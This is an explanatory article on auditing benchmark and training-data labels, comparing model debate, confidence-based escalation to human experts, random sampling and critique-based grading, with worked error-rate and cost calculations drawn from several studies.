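Models and question writers sometimes make the same mistake. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asked how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after being opened in a sterile environment, and the answer key gave one hour. FutureHouse read the pharmacy standard as applying the one-hour limit to vials but not to ampoules, which should be used immediately, and an independent expert agreed. FutureHouse found that slides on a pharmacy board's website had misled AI research tools, and it suspects they misled the question's writer too. Auditors who checked only the questions where such tools' answers differed from the key would have missed this one.

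The bias is smaller when a model is unlikely to match a wrong answer key. Most problems in TheoPhysEval have long numerical answers, so a model would have to make the contributor's exact mistake to match a wrong key. On a four-option question, a guess matches a wrong key about a quarter of the time.

Rescoring can introduce a similar bias. Epoch AI corrected the wording of one FrontierMath problem in January 2026 and retested it only on models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. This saved money and probably made little difference, but weaker models had no chance to gain the point.

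Checking disagreements first is still efficient. In the example above, nearly half of the 170 disputed entries have wrong keys, compared with 20 of the other 830, or about 2%. Using several dissimilar models to find disputes would catch some of those 20 errors, but not the ones that all the models share. Zhai and colleagues suggest using models' stated confidence as another clue. When they repaired badly worded questions, average confidence rose by between 2 and 11 points depending on the model, which may be too little to identify individual questions reliably.

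The simplest remedy is to have experts also check a random sample of the entries that nobody disputes. If they check 125 of the 830 and find three wrong keys, the maintainer can estimate that the whole group has about 20. The maintainer can then publish an error rate for the whole benchmark and correct the model's average score, although the other 17 wrong keys remain unidentified. If the experts find no errors in a sample of 300, the maintainer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the undisputed entries are wrong.

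## Auditing labels in bulk

Experts could review every question in Humanity's Last Exam because there were only 2,500. Data suppliers and maintainers of larger benchmarks often have far more labels than that, and no list of disputed ones. They need a procedure that goes through all the labels and flags those most likely to be wrong. Three rates describe how well it works:

- **Recall** is the share of wrong labels that it flags.
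- **The false-flag rate** is the share of correct labels that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of its flags that are right.

Flagging every label gives perfect recall, so recall means little without one of the other rates. Precision also depends on how many labels were wrong to begin with, so the precision measured on one dataset may not hold for another.

### More errors caught and more false flags

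The largest reported gain from debate comes from the system that Scale AI built to check the training data it sells. On its most advanced dataset, the company reports that debate caught 82% of wrong answers and a single model caught 23%. The system, called "solve-then-debate", works as follows:

1. Two models solve the problem independently.
2. If they agree with each other and with the submitted answer, there is no debate.
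3. Otherwise, they debate over several rounds.
4. A third model decides whether the submitted answer and its reasoning are correct.

Scale AI tested one version with leading commercial models from mid-2025 and another with smaller open models, including a judge with eight billion parameters. Debate improved recall by at most 35 percentage points with the commercial models, so the 59-point gain must have come from the open ones. The company suggests collaboration helps more when the individual models are weak. Scale AI gave the single model its maximum reasoning budget, which only roughly matches the computation a debate uses.

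The tests used questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and a private dataset. The private dataset already contained contributors' mistakes, but models had to write plausible wrong answers for the two public benchmarks. Scale AI balanced every test set so that half the answers were wrong.

The false-flag rate rose by 29 points on average, so some of the extra recall came from flagging more answers. If that average held on the private dataset, debate raised the share of wrong answers flagged by 59 points and the share of right answers flagged by 29, which is still an improvement in telling them apart. The design makes false flags likely on hard questions. At the time, the best model scored below 30% on Humanity's Last Exam. On most questions that hard, the debaters would get the answer wrong themselves and dispute a correct one, leaving a weaker model to decide.

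Scale AI considers the extra false flags worthwhile because its first priority is to keep wrong answers from reaching customers. In production, it ran the debate just before the final human review, and the share of items that the reviewer flagged fell from 9% to 1%. Two experts had already attempted each item independently, so the 9% were items that ordinary checking had missed. But the drop doesn't measure how many good answers the debate also held back.

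The company also used debates to give contributors hints while they worked, without revealing the answer. Only 15% of contributors engaged with the hints, and 87% of those, or about 13% of all contributors, changed a wrong answer to the right one.

### Accepting only well-supported answers

The debate study in *VeRA* used five copies of GPT-5.2, each with a different job:

- checking the algebra and formal consistency
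- checking that the theorems used actually apply
- solving the problem independently
- testing boundary cases and claims that a result is the best possible
- cross-checking by numerical or symbolic calculation

This was closer to a review panel than to debate in its original form, because no agent had to defend an assigned side and there was no separate judge. Each agent listed ways the answer could fail, made its own check, considered the strongest opposing argument, and marked the answer as supported, refuted or undecided. In each round, the agents saw the vote and the remaining disagreements, and each had to answer an opposing claim and make a new check. The process ran for up to five rounds, but a unanimous vote could end it after two. The panel accepted an answer only if at least three agents marked it as supported, so it could reject an answer that no agent had marked as refuted.

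The researchers tested the panel on 58 hard competition problems, each with one correct answer and two or three wrong ones. The table shows averages over three runs for the panel and for a single call to the same model. In the last three rows, each rejection counts as a flag.

| Result | Single judge | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 137 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Correct answers rejected, out of 58 | 27.7 | 21.0 |
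| Share of accepted answers that were correct | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Recall | 82% | 98% |
| False-flag rate | 48% | 36% |
| Precision of flags | 80% | 86% |

*VeRA* uses "precision" to mean the share of accepted answers that were correct, which is the third row. An auditor looking for wrong labels needs the last row, where the panel's advantage is much smaller. The panel made both kinds of mistake less often, but it used up to 25 times as many model calls.

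The panel still rejected more than a third of the correct answers, because the solutions were too hard to check, agents raised mistaken objections, or the evidence was mixed. These false rejections do little harm when collecting new problems, since they only make the collection smaller. An auditor could instead flag a label only when three agents had refuted it, which would probably reduce false flags but would miss more errors.

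A separate check in *VeRA* shows how much such a threshold can matter. For each of 50 problems, a judge assessed five trial answers, some correct and some deliberately altered. When the judge had to get at least four of the five right for a problem to be accepted, the check let through one bad problem and rejected three good ones. Requiring all five kept out the bad problem but rejected 14 good ones.

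### Finding errors and correcting them

Debate can also reduce false flags if the critic challenges the flags. Parmar, Mehta and colleagues tested this at Meta on 100 tables of government data with planted errors (*When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, 2026). One model, the generator, flagged cells as wrong. A critic challenged the list of flagged cells, and the generator revised it.

With Claude 4 Sonnet, debate raised precision from 28% to 69% and recall from 17% to 44%. The F1 score, which combines the two and is low if either is low, rose from 0.191 to 0.465. A majority vote among five independent attempts scored only 0.176, so repeated attempts alone don't explain the gain. However, debate used over twice as many tokens as the vote.

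The gains were much smaller for Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1, at seven to eight points. With clearer formatting instructions, Gemini gained only about one point from debate. Its gain had been 31 points under the original instructions, when 87 of its 100 answers without debate scored zero because their formatting was unreadable. Claude's gain shrank to ten points on 15 tables with at least 10,000 rows.

When the models had to write a sequence of cleaning operations, all four scored lower with debate, by 1.6 to 15.5 points. None of those drops was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but a later comparison with more tasks found a significant seven-point drop for Claude. Parmar and colleagues attribute the drops to what they call "critique-induced confusion", in which the critic reports a problem that doesn't exist and the generator accepts it. Claude agreed with 95% of the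 critic's objections, and about half of the operations it added in response had no basis in the data.

They propose a condition for when debate helps. Let *g* be the share of items the generator gets right, *c* the critic's accuracy in judging an item, and *r* the chance that the generator corrects an error once the critic has identified it. Debate helps when

(1 − *g*)*cr* > *g*(1 − *c*).

The left side is the share of items that debate fixes, and the right side is the share it spoils. In error detection, *r* is close to 1, because correcting a false flag only means withdrawing it. When the generator has to write something new, it may replace one mistake with another, and Parmar and colleagues put *r* at about 0.2. Repairing individual cells was an exception, where debate raised the F1 score from 0.206 to 0.467. They attribute this to the fact that the critic could check each repair against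 the table.

The condition shows why automatically correcting a good answer key is risky. If 91% of the entries are right, the critic has to be more than 91% accurate for debate to improve the key, even if every correction is right. The critic has to be over 95% accurate if only half the corrections are right, and over 98% accurate if only a fifth are.

Parmar and colleagues report that the condition predicted whether debate would help for every type of task they studied, but this support is limited because their comparison table rates the critic's accuracy only as "high" or "low". They have better evidence for a remedy, which is to let the critic run code on the data and tell the generator to act only on objections that cite evidence. This scored 5.3 points higher than a single model. Giving a single model the same tools to check its own work did not improve its score.

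Debate can also reduce recall when one side has to defend a faulty answer. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), Chen, Niu and colleagues had pairs of models look for mistakes in GPT-4's answers and scored them with a metric that gives recall more weight than precision. In all six pairings, competitive debate scored lower than the better model did alone. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini scored 82 alone and 25 after a debate with DeepSeek-R1. Debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims.

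A cooperative version, in which debaters supplied missing evidence and conceded correct points, beat the better single model by two to three points when the two models were similarly capable. The models in this experiment are now old, but the result shows that debate doesn't always increase recall the way it did for Scale AI.

### When most labels are right

A procedure that does well on a balanced test can produce mostly false flags on real data. Suppose 90 of 1,000 labels are wrong, which matches the 9% rate that Scale AI saw in production before it added debate. A procedure that catches 82% of the wrong labels finds about 74 of them. If it also flags 30% of the 910 correct labels, it raises 273 false flags. Only 74 of its 347 flags, or about one in five, are right.

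The 30% rate is illustrative, but Scale AI's actual average with debate must be at least 29%, because it rose by 29 points. At its measured rates, the panel in *VeRA* would find 88 of the 90 errors in these labels but raise 329 false flags, so again only about a fifth of its flags would be right.

In general, if *b* is the share of labels that are wrong, *R* the recall and *F* the false-flag rate, then

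precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

The table uses 82% recall and a 30% false-flag rate throughout.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Flags per 1,000 labels | Errors found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 560 | 410 | 73% |
| 27% | 440 | 221 | 50% |
| 9% | 347 | 74 | 21% |
| 2% | 310 | 16 | 5% |

The first row matches a balanced test set, but real error rates vary widely. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, estimate that at least 27% of the test labels in MedCalc-Bench are wrong or impossible to compute. MedCalc-Bench tests models on calculating medical scores from patients' notes, and GPT-4 helped produce its labels. By contrast, *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) used 373 MMLU questions, of which experts had marked only nine (about 2%) as flawed.

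*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of the same effect. Experts rechecked every label that a group of models disputed in samples from four language datasets. In the dataset with the fewest errors, about 6% of labels were wrong, and the models were right in 28% of disputes. In the dataset with the most errors, 21% of labels were wrong, and the models were right in 62% of disputes.

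Labels that pass the check are much more reliable than the flags. In the 9% example, only 16 of the 653 unflagged labels (2.5%) are wrong. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a check by language models without debate. Three people reviewed 50 labels the models had rejected and 50 they had accepted, without knowing which were which. At least one reviewer objected to each of 29 rejected labels, but nobody objected to any of the accepted ones.

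### When the flags are worth reviewing

Whether a precision of one in five is good enough depends on what the maintainer does with the flags. The next table continues the 9% example and assumes the expert reviewers make no mistakes.

| What the maintainer does with the 347 flagged labels | Labels left | Labels still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the flags | 1,000 | 90 (9%) |
| Replaces each label with the models' answer | 1,000 | At least 289 (29%) |
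| Deletes them | 653 | 16 (2.5%) |
| Has experts review each one | 1,000 | 16 (1.6%) |

Automatically replacing disputed labels more than triples the number of wrong labels. Deleting the disputed items can make sense for a company selling training data, because it can collect more. Deletion is worse for a benchmark. Models are most likely to dispute correct answers to questions they can't solve, so deleting those questions makes the test easier.

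Having experts review only the flagged labels costs about a third as much as having them check every label, and finds 82% of the errors. At the earlier rates of $25 per expert check and $1.34 in model fees per label, debating all 1,000 labels and reviewing the flagged ones costs about $10,000, or $136 per error found. Having experts check all 1,000 costs $25,000, or $278 per error. If only 2% of labels are wrong, debate and review cost about $555 per error found. That may be worth paying to correct an error in a widely used benchmark, but not to correct one item among millions in a training set.

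A maintainer who already uses a single model should consider only what debate adds. If the single model catches 23% of errors and falsely flags 1% of correct labels, it finds 21 errors with 30 flags. Debate adds 317 flags, of which 53, or about one in six, are real errors. Checking the remaining labels at random would find an error about once in 14 tries. Reviewing the extra flags therefore makes sense if correcting an error is worth at least six expert checks plus the cost of the debates.

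Reviewers with limited time can start with the most suspicious labels. Nahum and colleagues found that over two-thirds of the labels that models disputed with more than 95% confidence were wrong. Ye and colleagues had models recompute the MedCalc-Bench labels without seeing the originals, then sent physicians 50 of the cases with the largest disagreements. The original label matched the physician's answer in only 20% of those 50 cases.

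A maintainer can also use models' existing scores to rank questions for review, without running any debates. Models that do well on the rest of a benchmark should usually do better on each question too, so a question on which weak models beat strong ones is suspicious. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used correlations between questions to pick the 50 most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks. Reviewers confirmed flaws in up to 84% of them. The method needs results from many different models, and the researchers recommend 60 to 80.

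Reviewing only the top of a ranked list will miss errors further down. The statistical signals in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* worked better than random inspection, but each found only two to four of the nine flawed MMLU questions. A maintainer could start with a ranking that takes little compute, then use debate for the labels it leaves uncertain.

Reviewers' mistakes matter most when few labels are wrong. Suppose reviewers fix every flagged label that is wrong but also spoil one in 20 of the flagged labels that are correct. In the 9% example, they fix 74 labels and spoil about 14. If 2% of the labels are wrong, they fix 16 and spoil about 15, so more than 300 expert checks leave the dataset almost no better.

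## Sending contested cases to scarce experts

Even when experts check only the labels that a procedure flags as wrong, they may have to look at hundreds of items per 1,000. Triage can reduce that number. Automated judges rule on every item, and a human expert sees only the cases they can't settle. Passing a case to the expert is called escalation. A typical procedure works like this:

1. Two or more models rule on each item.
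2. If they agree, their verdict stands.
3. If they disagree, they read each other's arguments and rule again, up to a fixed number of rounds.
4. If they still disagree, an expert receives the disputed claim and the transcript.
5. The expert rules, or leaves the case unresolved, as Alibaba's reviewers did with 689 questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, used this procedure to repair benchmarks for search engines. These benchmarks list which passages support the answer to a query. People have labelled only some of the passages, so a search engine can lose points for finding a good one that nobody labelled. Two copies of Llama 3.3 debated each passage. One started out calling it relevant and the other irrelevant, but either could switch sides. Out of 116,622 passages, they still disagreed on 12,182 after one round and 4,056 (3.5%)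 after two. Crowdworkers settled those 4,056 for about $506. The procedure found 29,824 relevant passages that the benchmarks had missed, more than four times the 6,976 they already listed.

On a test set that specialists had labelled, the debaters' agreed verdicts were 95.2% accurate, averaged over relevant and irrelevant passages. Three crowdworkers voting on every passage were 93.8% accurate.

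### What should trigger escalation

A split vote is the simplest trigger for escalating a case, because it needs no labelled data. Marro and colleagues use a strict version, in which people decide whenever the panel of models isn't unanimous. A larger panel splits more often, but its agreed verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate. When Ban and colleagues used four debaters instead of two, the share of escalated cases rose from 3.5% to 11.2%, and accuracy on the rest slipped to 94.3%.

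The main alternative to escalating cases where debaters disagree is to escalate those where a model has low confidence. In the same study, a single model that escalated the 3.5% of cases it was least sure about was only 82.1% accurate on the rest. It had to escalate half of all cases to match the debaters. This comparison overstates the benefit of using disagreement as the trigger, because the single model gave only a yes or no while the debaters wrote out their reasoning, at about seven times the cost. Accuracy across all passages was 95.1% when people settled the disputed cases, and still 93.3% when another call to the model did. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from better verdicts, and less from a better choice of cases to escalate.

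A verdict that changes during the debate is also a warning sign. Ban and colleagues made debaters continue on 651 passages where they had agreed after one round. In the next round the debaters stopped agreeing on 23 of the passages, and the number of wrong agreements fell from about 33 to about 25. If most of the roughly eight errors that disappeared were among those 23, about a third of the 23 original agreements had been wrong, compared with 5% of all 651. More rounds didn't help, and by the fifth the error rate was back to 5.1%.

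There is less evidence about escalating objections that nobody has answered. The running list of disagreements in *VeRA* could supply such objections. The design of *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) shows the risk of relying on votes alone. Three copies of GPT-5.5 check whether evidence supports a claim. One is a sceptic with a veto, but the rules count a two-vote majority first, so the other two can accept a claim without answering the sceptic's objection. Escalating the objection would keep it from being dropped, though only objections that come with evidence are worth an expert's time. Waiting for the debaters to declare a strong disagreement wouldn't work, because *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) found that they almost never do.

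### Choosing a confidence threshold

A maintainer who escalates on low confidence has to decide how low is too low. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose the threshold so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a stated rate:

1. Collect a calibration set that people have already labelled. Most of their experiments used 500 items.
2. Record the judge's verdict and confidence on each item.
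3. Start with a very high threshold. Among the verdicts it accepts, count how many disagree with people, and compute an upper confidence limit on the true rate of disagreement.
4. Lower the threshold in steps for as long as that limit stays within the allowed rate, *α*. Keep the last threshold that passes.

If *δ* is the accepted chance of an unlucky calibration set, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the chosen threshold *λ* satisfies

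P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ *λ*) ≥ 1 − *α*.

Suppose *α* and *δ* are both 10%. If a threshold accepts 200 calibration items with 12 disagreements, it passes, because the observed disagreement rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 9%. If a looser threshold accepts 300 items with 27 disagreements, it fails, because the observed rate is 9% but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11.5%.

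On conversations from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time. Jung and colleagues set a target of 85% agreement. Their system started with a cheap judge and moved to a stronger one only when the cheaper one wasn't confident enough. It judged 63% of the comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 85% covered 95% of the comparisons but met the target in only 0.1% of trials.

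The guarantee holds on average over accepted verdicts, and it assumes that new items resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested this assumption by calibrating on some models' answers and judging others', and the target still held in over 90% of trials. But Fiedler's biology results show that a judge's error rates can change sharply from one model to another. The guarantee also concerns agreement with people, who may be wrong or divided. People agreed with one another less on the comparisons that the system declined to judge, so escalating those may produce another opinion instead of a right answer.

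Later work applies the method to questions with right answers. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), an unsure judge searches the web and rules again, subject to a second threshold. With an error limit of 20%, searching raised the share of answers that one small judge could rule on from 7% to 82% on a set of real search queries. With a limit of 5%, no judge could rule on more than about a fifth of the answers in any set, and the judges could rule on hardly any answers to questions that combine several facts. These judges had at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger ones should do better.

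Strict error limits matter for answer keys, because new verdicts improve a key only if they are wrong less often than its existing entries. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 accepted items without a single mistake, and experts would have to label all of them first. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) offers a way to save experts some work on harder cases. A judge that can't certify one answer can still give a shortlist that very probably contains the answer people would prefer, so the expert has fewer candidates to compare.

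### Dividing fact checks between people and AI

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested confidence-based escalation at Google DeepMind. An AI rater judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate, researching each sentence online 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave the most common rating. People recruited online rated the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower.

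| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on the 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 after seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 84.5% | 91.3% |

People were worse than the AI overall but better on the sentences it was unsure about, so the combination beat both. The researchers picked the 62% threshold because it did well on these same sentences, which slightly inflates the result. Practice may also explain part of the gain in the last row, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, when the raters had become more skilled, the combination reached 90.3% with no AI help for the raters, and quotations no longer made a significant difference.

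Jain and colleagues also tested what to show people along with a contested case. Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments, as in a one-round debate, made no measurable difference. But Ban and colleagues found that transcripts raised crowdworkers' accuracy on escalated passages from 87.3% to 92.0%. Those workers could see the whole passage and use an argument to find the decisive sentence, whereas the fact checkers also had to decide which websites to believe. An expert should therefore see the quoted evidence first and then the arguments, without being told which side the models favoured.

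The DeepMind figures also show the limits of escalation. The AI made about 236 mistakes, but only 111 were on the 280 sentences that people rated. The system accepted the other 125, so even perfect experts would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

### When two judges disagree

Some contested cases are easy, and the judges disagree only because one of them is poor. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) introduces Omni-MATH-2, a cleaned-up version of the Omni-MATH benchmark of olympiad problems. Two automated judges compared models' answers with the reference answers on 4,181 clean questions. One was Omni-Judge, which the original benchmark's developers had trained for this job, and the other was GPT-5 mini. The two judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, or 8%.

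Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases where the question and reference answer were sound. It usually failed to see that two expressions were equal, such as 1/2 + √93/6 and (3 + √93)/6. Having mathematicians settle hundreds of such cases would waste their time. A maintainer should first have experts check a small sample of disagreements, and replace any judge that is nearly always wrong in those cases.

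The same sample was a good place to look for faults in the benchmark. In 14 of the 100 cases, the mathematicians found a wrong or incomplete reference answer or an ill-posed question, although one of the researchers had already read every problem twice. One problem asked for all pairs of positive integers (*m*, *n*) for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference answer listed four pairs, but GPT-5 described an infinite family that includes (9, 2), which works because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 mini marked this answer wrong because its instructions were to trust the reference. The mathematicians reviewed the problem only because Omni-Judge, the weaker judge, accepted the answer, though for bad reasons.

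### When the judges agree on a wrong answer

Triage based on disagreement can't catch a mistake that all the judges make. Omni-MATH has 61 problems that originally included an image, which was usually missing. For 28 of them, GPT-5 replied that it didn't have enough information, and a manual check confirmed that it was right. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. Escalating only disagreements would have sent one of the 28 cases to an expert. Both judges had to compare the reply with a reference answer, so the shared mistake may have come more from the instructions than from the models.

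Models also share mistakes when they answer questions themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, did so on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so two strong judges may make fewer mistakes than two weak ones, but a larger share of those mistakes may go unnoticed because both judges give the same wrong answer.

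Models' mistakes only partly overlap, though. Chen and colleagues found that when the better of two models was wrong, the other was right 18% to 77% of the time, depending on the pair and the task. A perfect referee could fix those mistakes by siding with the model that was right. On the rest, both models gave the same wrong verdict, since only two verdicts were possible. Pairs from different companies tended to share fewer mistakes. But a dissimilar judge also has to be good at the task. When Ban and colleagues paired Llama with Qwen, accuracy on agreed cases fell by 1.5 to 2.9 points because Qwen was weaker.

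Discussion can lead models that disagreed to settle on the same wrong answer, which hides a useful sign that a case is contested. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had groups of three models answer questions, read one another's reasoning and answer again. On commonsense questions, a majority vote was less accurate after the discussion than before it in all ten groups. The largest drop on any task was from 40% to 28%, on general-knowledge questions. Models often changed right answers to match their peers' wrong ones. These were small models from 2024 or earlier, but Jiang and colleagues' stronger pair, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, also usually gave up the right answer on Humanity's Last Exam. A maintainer should therefore record each model's answer before any discussion, and consider sending experts the cases where the models disagreed at first, even if they later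 agreed.

### Random checks of agreed cases

As with undisputed entries in an answer key, experts can estimate the number of hidden mistakes by checking a random sample of the agreed cases. Suppose a maintainer has 1,000 labels to verify, and an expert needs 15 minutes for each. The judges agree on 900 and escalate 100, which takes 25 expert hours. If 4% of the agreed verdicts are wrong, close to the rate that Ban and colleagues found, 36 mistakes remain that no expert has seen. In general,

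share of labels still wrong = (1 − *e*)*q* + *eh*,

where *e* is the escalation rate, *q* the error rate among agreed cases and *h* the experts' error rate on contested ones. If experts get a tenth of the contested cases wrong, 46 of the 1,000 final labels are wrong. That is a clear improvement if 90 were wrong to begin with, but it makes matters worse if only 40 were.

The maintainer can't tell which situation applies without knowing *q*. The table shows what a random check would reveal if 4% of the sampled verdicts were wrong.

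| Agreed cases checked | Mistakes found | Total expert hours, including the 100 contested cases | 95% range for the error rate among agreed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | Unknown |
| 50 | 2 | 37.5 | 0.5% to 14% |
| 150 | 6 | 62.5 | 1.5% to 8.5% |
| 300 | 12 | 100 | 2% to 7% |
| All 900 | 36 | 250 | Exactly 4% |

The ranges for 150 and 300 are slightly too wide because they aren't adjusted for the share of the 900 that each sample covers. Checking a sample of 150 takes more expert time than settling all the contested cases, but the total is still a quarter of the time a full review would take.

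Randomly checking agreed verdicts is a slow way to find individual mistakes. At a 4% error rate, an expert finds one every 25 checks, or about every six hours. If the judges' best guess is wrong in 40% of contested cases, as the AI rater's was on DeepMind's low-confidence sentences, an expert reviewing those cases corrects a mistake about every 40 minutes. The random sample is mainly useful for deciding whether to trust the other agreed verdicts. It can also reveal a pattern. If three of the six mistakes involve a missing image, the maintainer can search the other 750 agreed cases for the same fault.

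Experts who know that the judges agreed on a case may approve the verdict too readily, so the maintainer should mix the sampled cases with the contested ones and not tell the experts which are which. Every case should also come in the same format, with the arguments for both answers, because a missing transcript would show that nobody had disputed the verdict.

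## Grading answers that the graders could not check alone

Triage depends on an expert who can settle the cases that models can't. Some work has no such expert, because nobody has the answer and checking a proposed one in full would take too long. People may still be able to judge one alleged mistake at a time. Marro and colleagues designed their benchmark around that possibility, so that nobody has to decide whether a whole answer is right.

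### Correct until a critic proves otherwise

Marro and colleagues replace ordinary correctness with "critique-resilient correctness". An answer is critique-resilient if a given set of critics, within a fixed budget, can't produce an objection that the judge upholds. An answer can therefore lose this status if the critics or the judge improve, or if the budget grows.

Critics can make three kinds of objection:

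| Objection | What the critic alleges | Example from the NMR question | Result if the judge upholds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The answer contains a specific error | "Eight" ignores the ring flip | The answerer loses |
| Obscurity | A missing or unexplained step makes the answer impossible to check | "Four, by symmetry", without saying which carbons are equivalent | The answerer loses |
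| Ill-posedness | The question is defective | The question gives no temperature | The question is dropped and nobody scores |

The definition assumes that the judge never upholds an invalid objection. Under that assumption, an upheld objection proves that the answer is faulty, but an answer with no upheld objection may still be wrong.

The full procedure works like this:

1. A model writes a question on an assigned topic and answers it.
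2. Every other model may object to the question or to the writer's answer. One upheld objection is enough to reject the question. The writer gets up to five attempts.
3. Each of the other models answers the accepted question. A model that fails to answer loses.
4. The writer either accepts each answer or objects to it and supplies a witness.
5. The writer and the answerer debate the objection for up to five turns each, and either may concede.
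6. The models not involved in the dispute vote on it. A unanimous verdict stands. Otherwise, people read the objection, the witness and the debate, and rule on that objection alone.
7. The writer wins if the objection succeeds. The answerer wins if it fails, or if the writer accepted the answer. If people can't decide, the result doesn't count.

Step 2 stops a model from winning by asking questions that nobody, including itself, can answer. Nothing discourages a writer from objecting to every answer at step 4, because a failed objection leaves the writer no worse off than accepting the answer would. Judges can, however, throw out an objection that makes too many separate claims. No model tried objecting to every answer, but nobody had trained these models to win the game.

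### Turning wins and losses into scores

Nobody labels the questions as easy or hard. The scoring model infers their difficulty from the results:

Pr(win) = σ(*β* − *α* − *δ*), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)).

- Pr(win) is the probability that the answerer wins on a particular question.
- *β* is the answerer's strength.
- *α* is the writer's strength, both at posing hard questions and at finding mistakes in the answers.
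- *δ* is how much harder this question is than the writer's usual ones.
- σ turns the difference into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%.

If *β* is 2, *α* is 1 and *δ* is 0.5, the answerer has a 62% chance of winning. On an easier question by the same writer, where *δ* is −0.5, the chance is 82%.

This is a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to chess ratings. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once. Only differences between values affect the predictions, so Marro and colleagues fix the average *β* at zero. They also penalise extreme values because they estimate each question's difficulty from at most seven answers.

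Each writer gets a single *α* for both question writing and error finding because the results can't separate the two. When an answer survives, the question may have been easy or the writer may have missed a mistake. A writer who often misses mistakes gets a low *α*, so beating that writer adds little to an answerer's *β*. This limits how much a writer who is poor at finding errors can distort the rankings, but it corrects only for the writer's average performance.

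### How the eight models ranked

Eight models each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, making 352 questions. The other seven models then answered each question, making 2,464 answers. Four models that were at the frontier in late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale) each wrote an acceptable question in every area, while GPT-3.5 did so in only eight. After screening, 271 questions and their 1,897 answers remained.

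The frontier models came out on top, followed by Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4 and GPT-4o, with GPT-3.5 last. The answerers' ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 0.83 and 0.82 with scores on two others. (A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.)

These correlations are less impressive than they look. On AIME, the four frontier models scored between 89% and 96%, and the other four between 6% and 20%. A ranking that put the right four models on top and ordered each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76. The competitions are also so easy for the best models that the scores don't separate them, so they can't be used to test whether the new method can.

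Predicting new results is a better test of the scores. When Marro and colleagues fitted the scoring model to four-fifths of the questions, it predicted the winner in 92% of the remaining cases. Always predicting a win for the answerer would have been right 65% of the time. Predicting that the frontier four always win and the others always lose would have been right about 82% of the time, based on the models' estimated accuracy. The scoring model therefore captures more than the gap between the two groups.

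### Whether weak judges can grade stronger models

Marro and colleagues then had each model, including GPT-3.5, adjudicate in place of the humans. The rankings of answerers either stayed the same or had one adjacent pair swapped. Marro and colleagues treat weak models as stand-ins for people who will one day have to judge systems more capable than themselves, and conclude that this kind of judging can remain reliable.

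The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion because few of the mistakes came from strong models. GPT-5.4, which Marro and colleagues used as a substitute for the truth, judged 97% to 99% of the frontier models' answers correct. At those rates, the four frontier models gave only about 23 wrong answers to the screened questions, while the other four gave about 670. Most of the wrong answers GPT-3.5 graded therefore came from models like GPT-4o and Phi-4.

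The final adjudicator also had little influence on the models' ranking, and even a poor one could hardly have changed it. Writers accepted 1,201 answers and objected to 618. The panel unanimously upheld 566 of those objections and rejected ten, leaving only about 40 for people to decide, or about 2% of the results.

Nearly all the objections were valid, too. Based on the published totals, people upheld about 27 of the roughly 40 objections that reached them, so about 96% of all objections succeeded. A judge who upheld every objection without reading it would have matched the final verdict just as often.

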